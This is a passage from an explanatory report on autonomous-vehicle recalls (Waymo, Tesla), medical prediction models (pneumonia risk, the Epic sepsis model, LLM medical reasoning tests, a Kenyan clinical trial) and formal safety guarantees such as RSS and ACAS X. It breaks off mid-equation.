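On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, which might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, because a slower car keeps a better grip on the road. Deep water is dangerous for another reason. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. If no water gets in, a car of mass $m$ with an underside of area $A$ floats once the water rises above its floor by

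$$d = \frac{m}{\rho A}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. For a car of 2,200 kilograms with an underside of 8 square metres, $d$ is about 28 centimetres. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, so slowing down doesn't stop the car from floating.

To choose well, the car needed an estimate of the depth and a model of what deep water would do to it. A simpler rule, to stop whenever it couldn't rule out deep water, would have required neither. But another vehicle may run into a car that stops on a fast road in heavy rain. A designer who gave this danger too much weight could produce a car that slows but doesn't stop, so the fault may also lie in the designer's priorities. Waymo doesn't explain why its software behaved as it did.

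Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It didn't make the cars better at judging water. The remedy relies on the assurer's model, since engineers have to know where and when roads are likely to flood, and it can't cover floods they don't foresee. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

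### Closed lanes and California's freeway ban

Waymo has tried twice to correct how its cars behave around freeway roadworks, and the failures have returned both times. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes the first two episodes.

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

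The Phoenix cars didn't recognise the signs, which is a failure of detection. But the closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could also have prevented the failures by adding the closures to its maps. A car's explicit world model needs current information, and in this case it apparently lacked closures that road authorities already knew about.

Waymo says the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It doesn't say what those hazards were. A passenger on another ride that month told CBS News that his Waymo sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance.

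A row of cones marks a boundary that cars shouldn't cross, even through the gaps. A car that represents each cone only as a small solid object can drive between two of them without hitting anything. To act correctly, it has to represent the whole lane behind the cones as closed, even when the lane is empty. PlanT 2.0 made a different mistake about cones in simulation, where it steered around roadworks only when cones were present.

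Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo still recorded 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, three of them on the last day. It reports no collisions or injuries from these incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the incident counts from the new recall filing, 26E086. That recall and the one about police hand signals each cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

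On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. CBS News reports that the department cited two recent incidents. In one, three Waymos entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too.

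In a traffic break, officers drive slowly to hold traffic back, and every driver behind them has to stay there. A patrol car with a fault can move the same way, but other drivers may pass it when there is room. To tell the two apart, the autonomous car would have had to represent what the officers were trying to do. A simpler rule, never to pass police cars with their lights flashing on a freeway, would probably have been enough here, though it would leave the car stuck behind an officer who was waving it past.

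Waymo responded to the ban by suspending driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). The company told CBS News that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California's ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the department that it has made effective corrections. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane recall, and its only interim measure was to stay off freeways.

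### Cameras, hidden children and remote staff

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. A central question is whether the software detects poor camera visibility and responds in time.

A camera blinded by glare may show no pedestrian even when one is there, so the system has to represent how reliable its view is, as with the stop sign hidden by a lorry discussed earlier. But a simpler program could measure image quality and warn the driver early. Radar or lidar might have detected what the cameras missed, although dense fog or dust can affect lidar too. The driver may have been looking into the same glare, so these crashes can also involve a failure of human supervision.

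In January 2026, a Waymo struck a girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The crash resembles the hard case from the start of this report, in which a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle. NTSB investigators report that the girl left a car in a stationary queue and crossed quickly between that car and the one in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Head Topics reports that she was nine and had minor injuries.

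With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the child behind the van, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 metres from 10 mph. To stop in a shorter distance, the Waymo would have had to slow down before she appeared, either by predicting that a queue of cars at a school could hide children or by following a rule to drive very slowly there. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January (*ODI Resume*, 2026), and Head Topics reports that the agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough. The collision alone can't show that the car wasn't cautious enough, because a careful driver at the same speed might also have hit her.

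Waymo's problems during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 had more to do with its human support. Head Topics reports that cars stopped at dark traffic lights, held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them. Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that too many requests had arrived at once. A system that works well when cars send requests independently can fail when a single event makes them all do so together. For example, if 700 cars send one request each and each answer takes 30 seconds, a team of 70 needs five minutes to answer them all, and by then many of the first cars may have reached another dark light.

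### Sorting the failures

Most of these cases involve more than one kind of failure. The table includes possible contributions where investigators or companies haven't established the cause.

| Case | Detection | Prediction or memory | Priorities between rules | Human support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Classification kept changing | Motion history discarded | Braking held back to avoid false alarms | Safety driver looking at her phone |
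| Police hand signals | Traffic hid the officer | Order to stop possibly lost | Clear intersection possibly outranked the order | None reported |
| School buses before the fix | Bus detected | Bus's intention misjudged | Making way outranked waiting | None reported |
| School buses after the fix | Under investigation | Under investigation | Under investigation | Remote agent's error in one reported case |
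| Flooded road | Water detected | Effect of deep water possibly missing | Slowing possibly preferred to stopping | None reported |
| Construction zones, April and May | Signs or zones not recognised | Not stated | Other hazards ranked too high | Planned closures apparently not supplied |
| Traffic break, November | Not stated | Officers' purpose possibly misjudged | Passing possibly ranked too high | None reported |
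| Tesla in poor visibility | Cameras impaired | Unreliability of the view possibly missing | Not stated | Drivers failed to prevent the crashes |
| Santa Monica | Cars hid the child | Hidden child possibly not expected | Speed possibly too high for the place | None reported |
| San Francisco power cut | Lights were dark | Not the main problem | Confirmation possibly sought too often | Too many requests at once |

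The Uber and Waymo cars in these cases failed even though they had explicit world models. Their failures show that a car needs the right things in its model, but they can't show that pattern matching is unsafe. Uber's car tracked objects but discarded their histories, and Waymo's school-bus failure began when the car's prediction system made a poor prediction. Anyone who wants to require a separate world model for safety would have to explain what the model must contain and how to check that it does.

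The Tempe crash and the hidden officer case are the best evidence that a richer representation would have helped, because both cars needed information about something they had just observed. Better prediction wouldn't necessarily prevent the priority failures, because a car could predict perfectly what a bus will do and still drive past it if its rules rank making way above waiting. A perfect world model in the car also wouldn't correct a remote agent's wrong answer.

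In nearly every case, a short rule would have prevented the failure, but this is weak evidence for rules over world models because engineers can easily write the right rule once they know what happened. Waymo's corrections in April and June addressed freeway closures its cars had already encountered, and the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. This fits LeCun's warning about the long tail of unusual situations. It also weakens the case for his proposed solution, because Waymo's cars already predict what other road users will do and still fail in such situations.

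### Few injuries and the same failure again

Waymo's recalls are all compatible with its injury rate, which is far below that of human drivers. In the eight weeks of the original school-bus fault, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles, based on the pace NHTSA gave for late 2025. At Waymo's overall rate, it would have had about 11 injury crashes over that distance. The fault produced 12 citations. Even if one in twenty of those violations had injured someone, the expected number of injury crashes would have risen by only 0.6, which is too small a change to detect in the fleet's crash statistics.

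Breaking a traffic rule also doesn't usually cause a crash by itself. Waymo notes in its school-bus filing that its sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions were still working while its cars passed the buses. These sensors are a safeguard, but twelve violations without a collision are weak evidence that they're enough. Even if one violation in five led to a collision, there would be a 7 percent chance of twelve in a row without one.

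The failures repeat because the cars share their software. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but seven Waymos made much the same mistake on one day in May. A situation that is rare for any one car can therefore produce a cluster of failures across the fleet. Waymo's main safety comparison wouldn't include the freeway failures, because it covers only surface streets.

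The crash rates and the case reports don't contradict each other. The crash rates are much better evidence of how many people the fleet injures on ordinary trips, while the case reports are better evidence of whether the cars can handle a police officer or a closed lane. Regulators may reasonably restrict a fleet in one kind of place while its overall record remains good, as California did when it closed its freeways to Waymo but let its cars keep driving on surface streets.

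### Hindsight and missing denominators

Investigators know the outcome of each failure they review. Before the car in the Austin collision moved off, its software had to account for the possibility that the officer had left or had started waving it through, so the need to wait was less obvious than it seems in hindsight. A car that always waited would block traffic more often, and those delays rarely lead to a recall. Any proposed correction therefore needs testing in the ordinary situations where it would also change the car's behaviour.

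In hindsight, people can also fit almost any failure to the theory they favour. A supporter of world models can describe the school-bus failure as a poor model of what the bus would do, while a critic can describe it as a missing rule. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither shows which design would have failed less often. In a fair test, both sides would predict beforehand which unusual situations a given car would fail to handle.

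Companies choose much of what these documents contain. NHTSA's recall form has a space for describing the cause, which Waymo left blank in all three of its filings from December 2025 to July 2026. The company explained in some detail elsewhere in the form how the school-bus failure happened, but wrote only one sentence about why cars entered construction zones and gave no reason for the flooded-road failure.

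Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. Many US school buses carry cameras, so a Waymo that passes one illegally may be recorded, whereas a car that waits too long at an empty junction probably won't be. Waymo appears in most of these cases partly because it has driven far more driverless miles in the United States than its competitors. The number of recalls a company has had is therefore a poor measure of how unsafe its cars are.

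The filings also omit the encounters that the cars handled correctly. Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before it decided on the recall. In its information request, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo had encountered a stopped school bus. With those numbers, the agency could calculate how often the cars fail in these encounters and whether they failed less often after the fix.

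## Medical decisions tested outside the training data

Medical researchers can test a model on patients from a hospital whose data wasn't used in training, and they often publish the results. This makes it easier to see how a system performs under changed conditions in medicine than in driving. Medicine also has a famous example of an accurate prediction that would have been dangerous to act on.

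### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana's 2017 account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor earlier.

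The next table uses invented numbers to show why this pattern is a bad guide to admissions. Each row describes 100 patients with pneumonia.

| | Deaths with their usual hospital care | Deaths if sent home | Deaths that hospital care prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Without asthma | 8 | 10 | 2 |

A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict a 5 percent risk for patients with asthma and 8 percent for the others. If the hospital had room for only one group and sent home the one with the lower predicted risk, 33 people would die. If it sent the other group home, 15 would die. The model's forecast is

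$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.05$$

which holds only while doctors treat these patients as they did before. The decision depends on a different quantity,

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{home})) = 0.25$$

where $do$ marks an intervention.

A causal model would supply the second number, but in this example nobody with asthma went home, so the records don't contain that number, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Richens and Everitt's theorem leads to the same limit on learning from records alone. The hospital would need a trial, data from places that treat patients with asthma differently, or medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care to collect this data is usually unethical.

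The project team assumed that its neural networks had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. The team knew ways to correct that error but couldn't find out what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. It therefore chose logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of patient characteristics. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

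### When a forecast or a short rule is enough

Many medical decisions need only a forecast. A hospital planning next week's nursing shifts needs to know how many patients will arrive, and its plan doesn't change that number. A patient who wants to put her affairs in order needs to know how long she is likely to live under the care she will receive.

A forecast of a patient's risk can also indicate how much a treatment will help. If trials have shown that a cholesterol-lowering drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it prevents five heart attacks among 100 patients with a risk of 20 percent, and one among 100 patients with a risk of 4 percent. Doctors who give the drug to the patients at highest risk therefore give it to those who benefit most. This works only because trials measured the drug's effect and the forecast is of the risk without the drug. In the pneumonia records,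 by contrast, the forecast was of the risk with treatment.

Very short rules can work well in such cases. In the 1990s, Lee Green and David Mehr studied a Michigan hospital where doctors sent most patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. Their decision tree asks at most three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a certain change, in what doctors call the ST segment? If so, the patient goes to the unit.
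2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any other risk factor from a short list? One is enough for the unit.

Green and Mehr's decision tree identified heart attacks better than either the doctors' own judgement or a longer statistical formula, although it contains no model of the heart. It works because the patients most likely to be having a heart attack are also those the coronary care unit can help most, which Green and Mehr knew when they designed it.

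In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more broadly that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, because these are often about as accurate as unreadable ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Caruana and colleagues' results support her argument. They trained several models on the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested them on another 4,352. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and random forests, which are much harder to read, scored 0.846. The best score, 0.858, came from a readable model that adds up one curve for each measurement and a few terms for pairs of measurements.

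This readable model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor can see the asthma term and delete it. The doctor needs to understand how asthma, intensive care and death are connected to know that the term should be deleted. The people who check the score therefore need a causal model, even though the score can be calculated without one. This fits the interpretation of the claim in which the assurer needs the world model.

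Experts may still miss patterns that look less odd. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues could only suspect the same reason. The model also rated patients as lower risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. That is sensible where doctors skip the test for patients who look well. In a hospital that skipped it because the laboratory was short of staff, the model would underestimate the risk to sick patients.

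### Predictions that make themselves come true

The neural networks in the pneumonia project never influenced anyone's care. When doctors do act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to judge the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines how this can hide harm.

In a hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only patients likely to live another six months, and it predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore stops treating the people who benefit most.

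With invented numbers, and 100 patients in each group, the result might look like this:

| | Alive after six months, when everyone was treated | Alive after six months, when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

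A helpful model can also appear to get worse. If doctors use a model to find patients at high risk of a heart attack and then treat them successfully, some of the predicted heart attacks never happen and the AUC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that to interpret a change in AUC, one also has to know whom doctors treated before they had the model and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

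Hospitals also check calibration, which means that about 40 percent of patients with a predicted survival of 40 percent should survive. In the researchers' setting, a model that is well calibrated before and after doctors start using it can't have affected outcomes. Either the doctors treated everyone as before, or the treatments they changed made no difference. In the cancer example, the model predicts 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20 percent of those patients survive, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. A common response is to update the model with recent data, but the updated model would predict 20 percent and make withholding treatment seem even more reasonable.

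These results come from a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC, and the harm didn't depend on extreme treatment effects. The researchers don't measure how often such harm occurs in real hospitals.

They recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose which clinicians can use the model and then compare how their patients fare. Such a trial directly measures the effect of using the model. Interpreting the result doesn't require a causal model of the disease, though judging whether it will hold elsewhere may.

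### The same model in another hospital

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs fast treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63. It missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients.

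Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects to its use of billing codes to define sepsis. Results also varied greatly between hospitals, with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 across outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

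The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could partly repeat the doctor's conclusion, much as a driving network can learn to brake when the brake light comes on. In the 2021 study, only 7 percent of all patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on the same patients, across 227,091 visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold in each health system so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

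| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four systems, 2023–25 | Version 2, same four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better in every health system. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system tuned it on its own past patients. Better data and local training brought a large improvement without any model of how an infection spreads through the body, which is a point in favour of pattern matching.

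Local training also means the results apply only locally. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overload its nurses with alerts. Even with the right threshold, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. The figures also exclude the 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases that met the definition in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores that early.

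The second version's alerts may have improved its own results. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. The number of recorded cases stayed much the same after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The researchers didn't test whether fewer patients died.

Chest X-ray models failed in new hospitals for another reason: they had learned shortcuts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in X-rays. These networks looked accurate but failed in other hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used methods that reveal what a network relies on, and found that the networks depended on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. Such shortcuts arise easily when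 the images of sick and healthy people come from different places. If only the hospital that supplied the Covid images prints a letter in the corner, the letter predicts Covid perfectly. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists text on the image and the patient's position as typical shortcuts, and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily remove them.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. If two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients lying in bed, a network that relies on the patient's position will do well at both.

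Researchers can check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a detector can distinguish the Covid images from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut. COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals showed neither. Reading an X-ray doesn't require predicting the effect of any action, so a network may not need a causal model for it. But the people who choose which properties to test need some causal knowledge, such as that disease changes the lungs but doesn't change the lettering on the image.

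### Changing one fact in a medical question

Language models now do very well on medical examinations. On 793 questions from the Japanese national examination, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports scores between 95.6 and 97.2 percent for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models. A model could score well by reasoning about the patient or by relying on familiar associations between words, so researchers have begun to alter the questions to tell which.

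Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 68 examination questions with "None of the other answers". The medical content stayed the same, but all six models did worse. Accuracy fell from 93 to 84 percent for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and from 81 to 43 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers see this as a sign of pattern matching. The drop may partly reflect the new format, since people can also find it harder to reject every option than to recognise a right one. The study had no human comparison, and its models date from early 2025 or before.

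Changing a fact about the patient is a better test of whether a model uses the relevant facts. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of cases that differ in one fact, which determines whether a drug warning applies. For instance, a drug may be unsuitable for a 78-year-old but acceptable for a 48-year-old. All 28 models they tested did worse on these questions than on ordinary questions about the same kinds of rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

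| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a changed fact | Warning should apply | Warning should not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 70 | 75 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 84 | 63 | 70 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 48 | 62 | 35 |

The last two columns are more informative than the overall drop, which compares separate sets of ordinary and changed questions that may differ in difficulty. In 25 of the 28 models, accuracy was lower when the warning should have been withdrawn. The models' written reasons often mentioned the changed fact, but their answers still included the old warning. Similarly, the driving policy TransFuser++ detected a vehicle but did not respond to it.

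A needless warning is often the less harmful mistake, although it can deprive a patient of a useful drug. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, didn't have the bias towards warnings. It got both cases in a pair right 48 percent of the time, about as often as a model would if it made independent mistakes on 30 percent of the questions. Models trained specially on medical text did worse on average than general ones.

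Researchers can also test a model's causal knowledge by having it edit the case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models for the smallest edit to a case that would alter the correct answer. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded in more than 60 percent of its attempts, so the other five together succeeded in about 17 percent of theirs. The most common failure was an edit that left the correct answer unchanged.

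Other changes had more mixed effects. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), emotional language in the case lowered GPT-5's score by 39 percent but raised some other models' scores. All four leading models still recognised which problems were urgent. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), models given fabricated evidence for nonsensical or toxic treatments expressed hardly any more uncertainty than usual.

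Real records are also harder than examination questions because they are long and disorganised. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the choices that models and a hospital's specialists made between two heart-valve procedures for 80 patients. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the best result with the original records was 0.22. It rose to 0.63 when a person had summarised the records and the prompt included treatment guidelines. Most of the models are now old, but the difference shows how much human preparation can contribute to a good score.

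### Trials with patients

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, has added a language model to its record software. Clinical officers, who have three years of training, take notes during a consultation, and the model reads these notes and suggests corrections.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of the kind that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. In 16 clinics, the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the AI and 51 to work without it. The main analysis covered 9,347 of the 9,691 enrolled patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the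 odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI. The uncertainty range was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The AI did improve the clinical notes. Expert reviewers more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. But the software comments on those same notes, so the records may have improved more than the care did. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, but the officers with AI identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes.

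Reviewers also examined 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert. They rated 92 percent of its advice as safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases and partly in 57 percent. The reviewers judged 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Better use of the existing advice might therefore help patients more than a better model.

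Clinicians can also adopt harmful advice from AI software. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an audit of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, found harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of them. More than half of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 8.0 percent of the records, the software's advice led clinicians to remove a risk present in their first notes.

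In the trial, independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to the software, but only 31 patients in the main analysis died or went to hospital, too few to reveal a small difference. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare. The software cost about four cents per patient, so even a modest benefit could justify its use.

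## Formal guarantees and runtime monitors

Measuring how often a rare failure happens can take years of trials or driving. Engineers can sometimes avoid the wait by proving that a system can't fail in a certain way. In a formal proof, every step follows from stated assumptions by rules that a computer can check.

Engineers can prove some properties from a system's code alone, for example that a car's software commands hard braking whenever its distance reading drops below 40 metres. But a passenger wants to know that the car won't hit anything, and that also depends on the road. The same code that stops a car in time on dry asphalt may let it slide into a lorry when the road is icy, so nobody can prove from the code alone that the car won't crash.

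The proof needs a premise about the road, and that premise comes from the assurer's model even if the car has no world model of its own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that without a world model, one can verify how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, but not what outcomes those outputs lead to. Lu and colleagues' certificate for single transitions has the same requirement, since the assessor must already know the true probability.

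### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical version of five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. They don't guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it. RSS applies to any driving policy, including a pure pattern matcher.

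The simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. Let the rear car travel at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case that the model allows, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, $b_{\max}$, and stops after

$$\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond and might be accelerating at a rate $a$ until then. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ in that time and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

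$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

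Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and can then brake at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the second column of the table, a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 2.5 m/s², and the other values stay the same.

| | Rear car brakes at 4 | Rear car brakes at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
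| Rear car's travel before it brakes | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking | 55.13 m | 88.20 m |
| Front car's travel while braking | 25.00 m | 25.00 m |
| Safe distance | 40.38 m | 73.45 m |

A car that keeps a 40-metre gap on the wet road could hit the stopped car in front at about 46 km/h. The wet road also reduces how hard the front car can brake, but even if its maximum braking fell from 8 to 5 metres per second squared, the safe distance would be 58 metres. The proof is still valid, but it shows that 40 metres is enough if the rear car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, which it can't do on this road.

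To cover a whole journey, RSS adds a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too short. The rear car must start braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, because each response ends in a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling moving objects, to confirm the result for motion along the lane.

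Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't hold if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow, and want regulators to help set them. But assuming that the front car could stop instantly would raise the safe distance in the first column to 65 metres, and they note that traffic couldn't flow normally if every car drove this cautiously.

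### A decision table for aircraft

ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, shows how engineers can use a detailed world model to build a system that doesn't run one. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory started with an explicit probabilistic model of two aircraft meeting. A state $s$ includes their difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they pass each other and any advice already given. For each piece of advice $a$, the model gives the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of each next state, including how the pilots might respond. A near-collision has a very high cost, and an alert has a small one, because needless alerts distract pilots. A computer then works backwards from the moment when the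 aircraft pass each other and calculates the lowest expected cost from every state:

$$J(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,J(s') \Big]$$

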